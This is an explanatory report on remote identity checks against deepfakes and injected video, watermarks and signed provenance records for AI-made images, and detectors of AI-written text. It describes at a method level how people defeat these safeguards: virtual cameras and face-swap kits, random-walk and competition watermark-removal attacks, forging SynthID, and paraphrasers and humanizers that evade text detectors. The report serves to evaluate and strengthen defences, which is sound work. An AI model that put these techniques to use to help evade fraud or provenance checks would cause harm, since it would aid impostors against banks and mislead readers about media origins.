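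Vendors advertised both results. Paravision (2026) announced that it had beaten the best active system on security and user experience, and *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) announced that Identy.io was the only one of 18 vendors to let no attack through.

If 100 of 100,000 applications were attacks, as few as one in six of those rejected might be attacks, even at Paravision's error rates. A bank can ask rejected applicants to try again or visit a branch, but a second try also gives impostors another chance.

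### Video that never passed through the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false video into the software, bypassing the phone's camera. Ngan and colleagues did not test these attacks but noted that on personal devices, a virtual camera (a program that imitates a camera) is hard to tell from a real one.

A better face detector cannot solve this problem alone, because it analyzes only the picture. If the attacker injects an old recording of the real customer in place of the camera feed, the video contains no trace of a mask, a screen or a synthetic face. The software can prompt the user for a random movement that the recording does not include, but the attacker can make that movement while a program swaps in the customer's face in real time. Deepfake detectors may still catch the swap if it has flaws. Establishing whether the video came from the camera requires checking the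 device and the connection.

*X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) compared two ways of getting past the face-based age checks used by adult websites in Europe. Holding a second screen up to the camera worked in 5 of 10 attempts. Feeding in video through a simulated phone or a modified real one worked more often. Ten attempts are too few for a precise rate, but this difference is what one would expect if many providers already look for screens.

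Some defences therefore ignore the face. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes a system that looks for a virtual camera without using visual cues. Attackers have responded by tampering with the phone itself. ID Tech Wire's *Researchers Detail an Android Toolkit That Feeds Fake Video* (2026) describes a tool that works outside the bank's app, so the app receives what looks like an ordinary camera image. An app that inspects only its own input would miss this, but a check for modifications to the phone might catch it.

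Some providers run part of their face-checking software on the phone, which the attacker controls, and Trend Micro's *AI vs AI* points out that criminals can then study how the software's models work. The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, want video-capture systems to combine liveness tests, detection of injected video and random challenges.

### Asking the applicant to move

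In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) measured which movements expose a live face swap. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 in which a free program, either DeepFaceLive or FaceFusion, replaced their face with someone else's. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then performed at least five random actions. The researchers scored the video with an existing deepfake detector that had not been trained on output from either program.

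The table gives the detector's AUC for each action (0.5 is a coin toss, 1 is perfect).

| Action | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Changing expression | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Covering part of the face with a hand | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Two actions at once | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Averaged over all the actions in a session, the AUC rose to 0.988, from 0.878 when the volunteers held still. With only six volunteers, most differences between single actions could be due to chance. The clearest difference was with FaceFusion, where the AUC dropped when people covered their face, a challenge that had exposed older face swaps. This was probably because FaceFusion was running with a feature that keeps a hand in front of the face intact, but the researchers did not test it with the feature off.

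Attackers also took longer to complete each action, typically 3.6 to 4.0 seconds compared with 3.1 for genuine users. Part of the delay was processing time, which a faster computer would reduce. The complete system let through 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions, or 11%, which is a lot of honest customers to turn away. The attack software stayed the same throughout the test.

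### Forged identities for sale

Attackers no longer need to build any of this themselves. In November 2024, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, often involving altered or invented identity documents (FinCEN, 2024). The reports indicated that criminals opened accounts to move money, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2024). FinCEN also asked banks to mark such reports with a key term, which should make later counts more complete but harder to compare with earlier ones.

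At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber, an investigator at TD Bank, demonstrated ProKYC, one of the kits on sale. *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* (Seals, 2026) describes how an older version combined a photograph with stolen personal details to produce a fake passport and a video of its supposed owner moving their head. It could also imitate a phone's camera feed.

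As companies began to detect deepfakes, that version became less successful. Sellers on Telegram now offer versions tailored to particular cryptocurrency exchanges and financial companies. These can produce a picture of the invented customer holding the invented document, with matching location data. The kit's makers evidently added each of these features to get past a check that companies had introduced.

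American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* reports that everything a criminal needs to do this costs less than $300. A demonstration of the kit shows what it can do, but not how often it works against a given bank. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reports that, of 17 face-swapping tools, many were still imperfect, but some could already impersonate a person convincingly in real time.

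That same month, Spanish police arrested a man who had allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people. He wanted digital certificates, which let the holder sign documents with legal force. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) describes the alleged equipment as deepfake software, forged documents, and a lighting rig that imitated the documents' security features on video. He also had more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices. He can have tried most of the identities only once, so each failure probably used up a stolen identity.

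His software failed for a moment and showed his real face to the camera. The Dutch case also came to light through a careless mistake. Offenders who make no such mistakes may never appear in police records, so these cases are a poor guide to how often the checks fail.

### What the testing standards cover

The main international standard for liveness tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, deals with presentation attacks. Firc and colleagues note that it does not cover video injected through a virtual camera, so a product can pass without being tested for injection. A newer European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection. It allows a product to reject up to 15% of genuine users, according to iProov (2026), a vendor.

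Vendors have reported perfect scores in injection tests. ID Tech Wire's *Aware reports zero injection attack bypasses in BixeLab CEN/TS 18099 evaluation* (2026) describes 600 injections of ten types of material by four methods, none of which succeeded. *The Next Frontier of Identity Fraud*, from another vendor, ADVANCE.AI, reports the same result from 600 injections. If all 600 attempts were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.5%. But ten types and four methods make at most 40 combinations, so most of the attempts repeated others with small variations, and the result is little evidence of how the systems would handle combinations that weren't tested.

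Most of these tests give an attacker no chance to adapt. Ngan and colleagues used archived images, and the Department of Homeland Security tested passive products on samples it had already collected. The closest to an adaptive test is the laboratory Ingenium's evaluation of an iProov product. SecurityBrief reports that the evaluation took 40 days and included an attempt to find a working injection method, which failed. The product rejected 1.3% of genuine users. Ingenium's evaluation is better evidence than a test using a fixed list of attacks, but it covers only one laboratory and one product, and people who sell attack kits can keep trying for longer than 40 days.

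### Why vendors' growth figures are weak evidence

Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof* cites a claim by CaraComp, which sells facial comparison tools, that injection attacks had risen 783%. That percentage does not show how many attacks there were, since a rise from 12 to 106 would also be 783%. Vendors can count only the attacks they detect, so the number grows when they gain customers or improve their software, even if criminals do nothing new. One person's repeated attempts may also be counted separately. A market forecast covered by Biometric Update predicts 122 million injection attempts in 2026 and more than 301 million in 2028, but these figures do not show how many attempts would succeed. The same forecast predicts billions of checks, which are sales opportunities for vendors.

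An accuracy figure alone doesn't show how well software detects fakes. Liang (October 2026) reported in *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox* that Ping An had achieved over 96% accuracy in a trial overseen by Hong Kong's banking regulator. But if one applicant in 1,000 were fake, software that accepted everybody would be 99.9% accurate while catching no fakes.

### Chips, wallets and genuine customers

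A bank can avoid judging a photograph of a passport by having the customer's phone read the passport's chip. The issuing country signs the chip's data cryptographically, so a forger who can print a perfect page cannot produce a valid signature. The chip also holds a digital copy of the photo, so the software does not have to crop it from a picture of the page. Inverid, which sells this approach, argues for it in *ENISA good practices for remote ID proofing call for NFC-based IDV*. Reading the chip would have stopped anyone who had only a copy of a document, such as the copies sent in reply to the Amsterdam flat advert. But a thief with the actual passport could read its chip, so the bank still needs the face match and the liveness test. Many identity documents also have no chip that a phone can read.

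The EU's planned digital identity wallets would let people prove their identity once and then show a signed credential to each bank or website. The face check would happen when the wallet is issued. ANSSI and BSI wrote their recommendations for that step, where a mistake is more serious because an impostor could use the wallet at every service that accepts it. The Spanish suspect was trying to obtain a similar credential.

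These checks do not stop a person from opening an account in their own name and selling it to a criminal, because the document, the face and the video are all genuine. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) reports research by the identity company Socure, according to which offenders are exploiting genuine identities to get past traditional checks. Socure sells its own checks, but the weakness exists whether or not its figures are right.

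The bank can catch such an account only by watching how the customer uses it, for example if several strangers pay in large sums that are moved out within minutes. Fraud scoring works less well here than for an established customer because there are no past payments to compare with the new ones. A low transfer limit in the first weeks reduces how much a criminal can move before the bank has seen enough activity to judge the account, but it also annoys honest new customers who need to make a large payment, such as for a car.

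## Watermarks and signed records for AI-made images and video

A bank can trust the photo in a passport chip because the issuing country signed it. Most pictures and videos online lack such evidence, so AI companies, camera makers and researchers have developed three ways to tell where they came from: hidden watermarks, signed records, and detectors that look for traces of AI generation.

### What each method can prove

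Google hides a watermark called SynthID in the pictures its AI generators make. Google DeepMind (2023) describes training two neural networks together, one to make small changes to a picture that people should not notice and the other to detect those changes. The mark is meant to survive filters, colour changes and compression. According to Rijo's *Explaining SynthID* (2026), Google had marked over 100 billion images and videos by May 2026.

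Some other watermarks hide a message of 100 bits (ones and zeros). An unmarked picture matches about 50 of them by chance. If the detector flags any picture that matches at least 70, it wrongly flags about one unmarked picture in 25,000. The operator can lower that rate by requiring more matches, but the mark then becomes easier to remove.

A signed record states how a picture was made or edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The camera or program that made or edited the picture writes the record, adds a digital fingerprint of the file, and signs the whole record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against a certificate that identifies the signer. If someone changes the picture without signing a new record, the fingerprint no longer matches.

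A passive detector is software trained on real and AI-made examples to spot traces of generation, such as unusual noise or inconsistent lighting. It works without cooperation from whoever made the picture.

| Method | What a positive result shows | Why a negative result proves little |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden watermark | The generator marked the picture, or someone forged its mark | The generator may not add marks, or someone may have removed this one |
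| Signed record | The holder of a certain key signed this record for this exact file | Most files have no record, and records are easy to lose |
| Passive detector | The picture resembles AI-made examples | A newer generator may leave different traces |

A valid signature does not prove that the scene was real. A camera can truthfully sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake.

### Removing a mark and forging one

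Removing a mark lets an AI-made picture pass as real, while forging one lets someone dismiss a real photograph as AI-made. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) defines the two formally. Let D(I) be 1 if the detector finds a mark in picture I and 0 if it does not, and let d measure how different two pictures look. To remove the mark from a picture I_w, an attacker needs a change δ such that

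D(I_w + δ) = 0 and d(I_w + δ, I_w) ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest acceptable difference. To forge a mark on an unmarked picture I_b, the attacker needs a change such that

D(I_b + δ) = 1 and d(I_b + δ, I_b) ≤ ε.

In the 100-bit example, an attacker can remove a perfect mark by spoiling 31 bits, without knowing the message. A forger has to get at least 70 bits right. Guessing would work about once in 25,000 attempts, so the forger has to learn something about the message, for example by studying marked pictures.

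Protecting a watermark against forgery may not prevent its removal. *PGID* (2026) notes that some designers tie the mark to the picture's content so that it won't match if copied to another picture, but attackers can still remove it. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) found that adding a second watermark can erase the first, which would let the last person to mark a picture claim to have made it. A simple classifier could also identify the watermarking method, although the marks are supposed to be undetectable without the key.

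A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is not AI-made, even when nobody has tried to remove marks, because many generators add none and people can run some generators on their own computers with the marking step left out. Suppose half the pictures in a batch are AI-made, 60% of those came from generators that add marks, and the detector finds 90% of the marks. A picture with no detected mark still has a 32% chance of being AI-made. If people removed marks until the detector found only 10% of them, the chance would be 48%, close to the 50% chance before the check.

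### Why a determined attacker can remove any strong watermark

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The paper calls a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly reducing the output's quality. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as small edits.

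Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can calculate a score Q(x, y), between 0 and 1, for how well a picture y answers a prompt x. They argue that this is realistic because judging a picture should be no harder than making one.

They also assume that the attacker can make small random changes, each with at least some fixed chance of keeping the quality as high as before. A long series of these changes must be able to lead from any good picture to any other through good pictures only, without getting stuck in a repeating cycle. The attacker needs neither the secret key nor any knowledge of the watermarking method.

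The attacker makes a random change to the picture, undoes it if the picture is no longer good enough, and repeats. This is a random walk through the set of good pictures. After enough steps, where the walk ends hardly depends on where it began. The attacker also made every change without using the key, so the final picture is almost independent of the key. The detector will flag it about as often as it flags a picture that never had a mark.

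If every change preserved quality, the attack would succeed with probability of at least

(1 − f)(1 − e),

where f is the detector's false positive rate and e is how far the walk still is from forgetting its starting point. More steps bring e close to zero. A defender could reduce the attacker's chances only by raising f, which would mean flagging more innocent pictures. When some changes spoil the picture, the attacker needs about 1/p tries per step, so at p = 25% a walk of 1,000 steps takes about 4,000 tries. The main theorem guarantees a success rate of only about (1 − f)/2, because it assumes that the walk works only for pictures of at least median quality. Assuming that it works for nearly all pictures brings the rate close to 1 − f.

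The assumption about small changes fails if a prompt has only one good answer, but then the generator cannot hide a watermark either, because it needs several good answers to choose from. Zhang and colleagues use this to argue that better models will favour the attacker. Someone could add conditions to a prompt until only one good answer was left, and a model able to follow that prompt could not watermark its answer. They present this as a thought experiment, and the models of 2023 could not follow such prompts.

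Zhang and colleagues also tried the random walk on two image watermarks, Stable Signature and the default mark of the Stable Diffusion generators, using a somewhat weaker generator to make the changes. They measured each mark by its p-value, the chance that an unmarked picture would match it at least as well. After 100 accepted changes, the average p-value rose from about 0.000006 to 0.06 for Stable Signature and from 0.00002 to 0.21 for the other mark. An AI judge slightly preferred the originals. They call these results preliminary because the generator that made the changes was not much weaker than the ones they attacked, and an attacker who already has an equally good generator without a watermark can use that instead.

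The theorem does not limit how many steps the walk might need, and real judges of quality make mistakes. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both points on watermarked text. After up to 1,000 edits, language models still correctly identified which of two originals a text came from in all 4,555 tests. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% against human ratings. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, or about 10% counting only cases where people agreed that the quality had held up.

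These are good reasons to doubt that a random walk is a practical way to remove marks from text. But an attacker does not have to erase every trace of the original, only enough of the mark to get below the detector's threshold. Zhang and colleagues themselves say their attack is inefficient and its advantage is that it is general. Researchers have found faster methods for images.

### A contest to erase watermarks

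In 2024 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS held "Erasing the Invisible", a competition to remove invisible watermarks from images. It drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams, according to *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* by Ding, An and colleagues. On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of the images while keeping their quality high.

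The NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge had two tracks, each with 300 watermarked images. Teams knew the watermarking methods but not their settings in one track, and knew neither in the other. The organisers set the detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) report the best teams' results in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*.

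| Rank in the track | Marks still detected, method known | Marks still detected, method unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 12.7% | 8.7% |

Keeping the watermarking method secret gave little protection. Shamshad and colleagues attacked images without knowing the method by sorting them according to the visible traces that different watermarks leave, then attacking each group separately. When they knew the method, they trained software against one of the two marks in less than two hours on a single graphics processor, and defeated the other with a very simple change that required no training.

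Their first version left only 2.3% of watermarks detectable but spoiled the colours and contrast. Fixing the colours and contrast raised the detectable share to 3.7%.

The competition gave attackers some help by letting them submit up to five times a day and see their scores, which the operator of a private detector could withhold. The organisers also chose the watermarks in advance and did not change them in response to the attacks. The competition is still much stronger evidence than a test of cropping and compression, because hundreds of teams were actively trying to win.

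### Attacks that need no feedback

Kassis and Hengartner (2024), in *UnMarker*, developed an attack at the University of Waterloo that works without feedback from a detector or knowledge of the watermark, so withholding feedback would not have stopped it. A designer can hide a watermark only in a picture's fine detail or in its broader, smoother patterns, so UnMarker disturbs both.

Kassis and Hengartner report that their attack reduced the highest detection rate for marks woven into a picture's structure to 43%. Their conclusion that these marks are useless goes too far, because a 43% detection rate with few false positives would still identify many ordinary AI pictures whose makers had tried to hide their origin. It is no defence, however, against one carefully made fake. According to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, the attack worked more than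 half the time on different AI models, including those that use SynthID and Stable Signature.

*DeMark* (2026), which presents a rival attack, says that UnMarker visibly reduces image quality and can take five minutes per image. The processing time matters mainly to someone removing watermarks from many images.

General-purpose image models can also remove watermarks, and they require less skill. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) compared UnMarker with OpenAI's GPT-4o on pictures made from 100 prompts and marked with the Tree-Ring watermark. GPT-4o removed the watermark more effectively than UnMarker did without cropping. UnMarker did better when it cropped the pictures, leaving 18% of the watermarks detectable, compared with 56% for GPT-4o.

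Defenders have started to design watermarks to resist the UnMarker attack. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) proposes layering two marks, one in the fine detail and one in the broader structure. A mark designed to resist one known attack still needs to be tested against attackers who know its design.

### SynthID under attack in 2026

*Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* (Weatherbed, 2026) reported that in April 2026 a software developer known as Aloshdenny claimed to have worked out how to strip SynthID marks from pictures and insert them into others. According to AI Directory, the developer had no special access and looked for a pattern common to about 200 pictures made with Google's Gemini. Google replied that it "is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks". This reply leaves open whether the tool sometimes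 weakens the mark, which is closer to what the developer claimed. The claim about insertion matters more, because a forged SynthID mark could discredit a real photograph.

*MarkNull* (2026) reports testing several removal methods on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator. SynthID withstood one of them but, according to the study, suffered a "catastrophic failure" against more advanced ones. The study describes itself as the first to test a commercial image watermark against removal, although the Waterloo researchers had already tried UnMarker on SynthID. The sample is also so small that even an attack that succeeded on all 20 pictures could plausibly have a true success rate as low as about 85%.

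The researchers had no direct access to Google's detector, so they asked the Gemini chatbot whether each picture had a mark. Gemini has not always answered that question reliably. In January The Intercept (2026) asked it about a doctored photograph of a woman crying that the White House had posted, and got contradictory answers. In July Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini seemed to repeat its result for the first file in a chat when users uploaded others. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed the problem. Neither case shows that the watermark itself failed, but someone checking a picture this way sees only the chatbot's answer.

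After the US senator Mitch McConnell went to hospital in June 2026, a hoax image of him spread online, and people shared screenshots of it on several platforms. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the SynthID watermark survived and exposed the image as AI-made. Whoever made the image apparently had not removed the watermark. OpenAI had begun adding SynthID to its own images in May, alongside C2PA records.

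### Sora's logo and Nikon's certificates

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Each video had a visible logo that moved around the picture, which made it harder to crop out. About a week later, the news site 404 Media reported that several websites offered to remove the logo. Its reporters tried three, and each removed it cleanly within seconds.

The visible logo on Sora videos was an easy target because anyone could see whether an attempt to remove it had worked. OpenAI also attached C2PA records and kept internal tools for tracing a video back to Sora, but neither helps a viewer whose copy lacks the record and who can't use the tools. Records often disappear without any attempt to deceive. The Chinese technology writer 科技小蘑菇 (2026) notes in *谷歌撤下最后一道护栏* that a screenshot or a change of file format can remove them, and that most large social media platforms strip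 some or all of this data from uploaded files.

In August 2026 Google made the visible mark on Gemini's pictures, videos and music optional, except in countries where the law requires it. The hidden SynthID mark stays, according to *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026). Removing the visible mark had been among the ten most popular requests in a survey of Gemini users.

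In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. Within weeks a photographer showed that its multiple-exposure mode, which blends several frames, could make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. The cryptography worked correctly, so anyone checking the file would have found a valid signature on a false record. In September Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued.

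### What revocation can repair

Revocation works because each record identifies the certificate used to sign it. Once Nikon put its certificates on a public revocation list, any verification program that checked the list could reject every picture signed with them, including fakes that nobody had noticed. Honest photographers also lost their proof of authenticity. After correcting the camera's software, a manufacturer can issue new certificates, and fakes signed with the old ones remain invalid, but programs that do not check the list will still accept those fakes.

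If attackers find a way to make fakes that a passive detector misses, the developer has no certificate to cancel and cannot look up which earlier pictures passed for that reason. Retraining the detector on the new fakes may help it catch similar ones, but it also changes the scores of other pictures, and attackers can start testing the new version at once. Anyone with a copy of the old detector may keep using it.

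If forgers learned to copy Google's watermark, Google could put a different one on new images and videos, but it would have to keep the old detector running for the more than 100 billion it has already marked. Forgers could keep using the old mark for as long as that detector ran. Turning it off would stop those forgeries but leave the older files without a usable mark.

### Passive detectors on fakes from real circulation

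A detector can do very well on fakes from generators it was trained on and badly on fakes that people actually share. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) measured the difference using media that circulated in 2024, collected from social media and from users of a deepfake-checking service. The collection contained 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

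Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUC of the best open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A fall of that size would leave a detector that had scored close to 1 little better than chance. Commercial detectors and open-source ones retrained on part of the collection did better, but none matched the accuracy of human forensic analysts.

The generators of 2024 are now old, so those scores are a poor guide to how any detector would do today. Newer experiments have mostly used fakes that the researchers made themselves. The detector in the face-swap study by Firc and colleagues did better than the 2024 results would suggest, but only on a small set of such fakes. *Beyond Generation* (2026) explores using general-purpose AI models to detect AI-made faces. It also describes attacks that remove the traces detectors rely on, so that a fake passes as genuine.

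Zhang and colleagues point out a more basic weakness of passive detectors, which is that their error rates depend on the real and fake pictures they check, and both change. A watermark's designer chooses a random key and can therefore limit false positives without knowing what real pictures look like. Passive detectors may also find fewer traces as generators get better at imitating real pictures.

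Even a watermark that people often remove can be more useful than a passive detector if it produces far fewer false alarms. Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are AI-made. A passive detector with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate would raise 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones. A watermark detector that found a mark in only half of the AI-made pictures, with a false positive rate of one in 25,000, would raise 50 correct alarms and probably no false ones. The newsroom could act on a detected mark, provided nobody had forged it, but would need other evidence about the remaining pictures.

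### The European marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires AI companies to put machine-readable marks on the images, video, audio and text their systems generate. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems launched from that date. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave systems already on the market another four months (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

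That extension ended on 2 December 2026. Companies that do not comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The Act requires the marking to be robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible. If *Watermarks in the Sand* is right, a mark that no determined person can remove is not feasible, so the Act cannot require one.

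Those who use AI to make deepfakes, or to write text that they publish on matters of public interest, have a separate duty to label this material visibly. Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026) reported the change on 2 August, the day it took effect.

On 10 June 2026, the European Commission announced the final version of a voluntary code on marking and labelling AI-generated content (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). One section covers how AI companies should mark content and make it detectable, and the other covers labelling by those who publish it (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The law firm Reed Smith reports that the code has since been formally judged adequate. Companies may comply in other ways, but Jones Day expects the code to become an important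 reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

Ball criticises the marking duty because a company can satisfy it with a mark that only machines can read, while most people cannot use the detectors. Someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat may learn nothing from the mark. Wider access to detectors would help them, but it would also let people check whether they had succeeded in removing a mark.

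## Detectors of AI-written text

The European marking duty also covers text. Edwards (2026) points out in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that text is harder to mark than pictures because people constantly copy, edit and mix it. A passage pasted into an email also loses any signed record attached to the original file. Teachers, editors and readers who want to know whether a person wrote something therefore depend on software that examines the words themselves.

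### How the detectors work

Some detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai work this way. The classifier learns whatever separates the two collections, and even its makers may be unable to explain why a particular essay got a high score.

Other detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and AI-written text tends to use words with high probabilities. The usual measure is perplexity, which would be 20 if the model had given every word a probability of one in 20. Detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. Epoch AI describes GPTZero, another commercial detector, as relying on perplexity and on how much it varies within the text. This approach can mistake human writing for AI-written text,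 because some people also write predictably.

A watermark requires the AI company's cooperation. In one early design, a secret key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before each new word, and the model favours green words. Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green words. An unmarked text of n words should have about n/2 of them, so the test is

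z = (G − n/2) / (√n/2),

where G is the number of green words and z is how many standard deviations it lies above the expected number. If 130 of 200 words are green, z is 4.2, which would happen in fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts. If 13 of 20 words are green, the share is the same but proves nothing, because about 13% of unmarked texts that short would have at least as many.

Anthropic marks text from its Claude models with a version of Google's SynthID-Text, which does not favour any list of words overall. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the model often has several equally good next words, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one using a random number. The watermark replaces that number with one calculated from a key and the last few words, and a checker with the key can test whether the word choices match the calculated numbers.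 The watermark cannot mark passages where only one word is right, as in much computer code.

### The best any detector could do

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every detector. It depends on the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest possible gap between the share of AI texts and the share of human texts that any single rule could flag. TV is 0 if AI and human writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. A detector's sensitivity can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Adding this up over all thresholds gives a limit on the AUC (0.5 is a coin toss, 1 is perfect):

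AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector could catch at most 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

The theorem does not determine how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume it will shrink as models get better at imitating people. They found this trend in a small artificial language and across the four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, but they acknowledge that measuring TV for real text is extremely difficult.

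Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a checker often has more than one text to go on. As an invented example, suppose 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts contain an exclamation mark, and they do not differ in any other way. TV is 0.2, and a single post reveals little. But among 100 posts from one account, a bot would average 60 with an exclamation mark and a person 40. A checker who flagged every account with more than 50 would be wrong only about 2% of the time. In general, the number of texts needed grows in proportion to

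(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A)),

where A is the desired AUC. Halving TV quadruples the number. A longer text helps in a similar way.

The two results are compatible, because the same limit applies to 100 posts taken together, which have a much larger TV than one post. The disagreement is about which situation is typical. In their simplest case, Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the texts are independent and that either a person or a machine wrote all of them. That may hold for a social media bot, but not for someone who writes half the posts and generates the rest. A teacher with one short essay also cannot collect 99 more. Both results also concern the best possible detector, which would have to know exactly how likely people and machines are to write any given text.

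### Early paraphrasing attacks

In 2023 Krishna and colleagues released DIPPER, a model that paraphrases AI text, and showed that it got past several detectors. Sadasivan and colleagues then used it to paraphrase the same text repeatedly. Masrour, Emi and Spero, who work for Pangram, tried DIPPER on SynthID-Text in *DAMAGE* (2025). The table shows how much AI text the detectors caught at a fixed false positive rate.

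| Detector | False positive rate | Caught before paraphrasing | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | 1% | 99.3% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI's classifier for GPT-2 text | 1% | 100% | 60% |
| SynthID-Text watermark | 5% | 87.6% | 5.4% |

After paraphrasing, the SynthID test did hardly better than flagging texts at random. The texts were short and came from a small model, which also explains why the test missed some before paraphrasing. But paraphrasing sometimes altered the content. Human raters gave 89% of Sadasivan and colleagues' paraphrases good marks for grammar or text quality, but only 70% for preserving the content.

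RAID, a public benchmark from 2024, includes paraphrased text and text with words swapped for synonyms. Masrour and colleagues report that, at a false positive rate of 5%, GPTZero caught 64% of the paraphrased texts and 61% of those with swapped words. Binoculars, a free detector that measures how predictable a text is, caught 80% and 44%, respectively.

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence in which the AI company stores everything its model writes and searches those records for close matches to a suspect text. Repeated paraphrasing cut the method's accuracy from 100% to below 60%. The method also makes it easy to frame an honest writer. If someone asks the model to paraphrase a student's essay, the paraphrase is stored, and the student's original then looks AI-written because it closely matches. This attack worked every time Sadasivan and colleagues tried it.

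### Current detectors on current models

In June 2026, Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages were written by 99 authors before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the AI passages, some from a simple request and others imitating a particular author.

| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
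| Ordinary AI passages missed | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| AI imitations of an author missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |

Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to detect. Pangram missed a quarter of them, including 16 of the 33 that Gemini wrote.

TV must therefore still be close to 1 for ordinary AI passages of this length, even though models have improved greatly since GPT-2. Sadasivan and colleagues' prediction has not come true for people who simply ask a chatbot for an essay. One likely reason is that AI companies train their models to be helpful assistants, which gives them a recognisable style. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that current detectors respond to traces of this training more than to anything common to all machine-written text. If they are right, detection could become much harder if companies changed how they train their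 models.

Detectors that rely on how predictable a text is may already be out of date. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had two 2026 models rewrite passages from American government agencies. Binoculars and a similar detector had AUCs of 0.37 and 0.39 on these rewrites, worse than chance. However, the researchers had told the models to write in an exaggerated AI style with long, abstract sentences, which is not how most people would use them.

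### Humanizers and retraining

Humanizers are online tools that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. Masrour and colleagues examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasers and sorted them by the quality of their writing. They then ran both human and AI documents through the best ones and retrained a detector on the output. They labelled each document by whether a person or an AI had written the original, so that the detector would learn to ignore the humanizer's changes. The table shows the results on student essays at each detector's normal threshold.

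| Detector | Plain AI essays caught | Humanized AI essays caught | Human essays wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| Pangram's model before retraining | 100% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| Pangram's model after retraining | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

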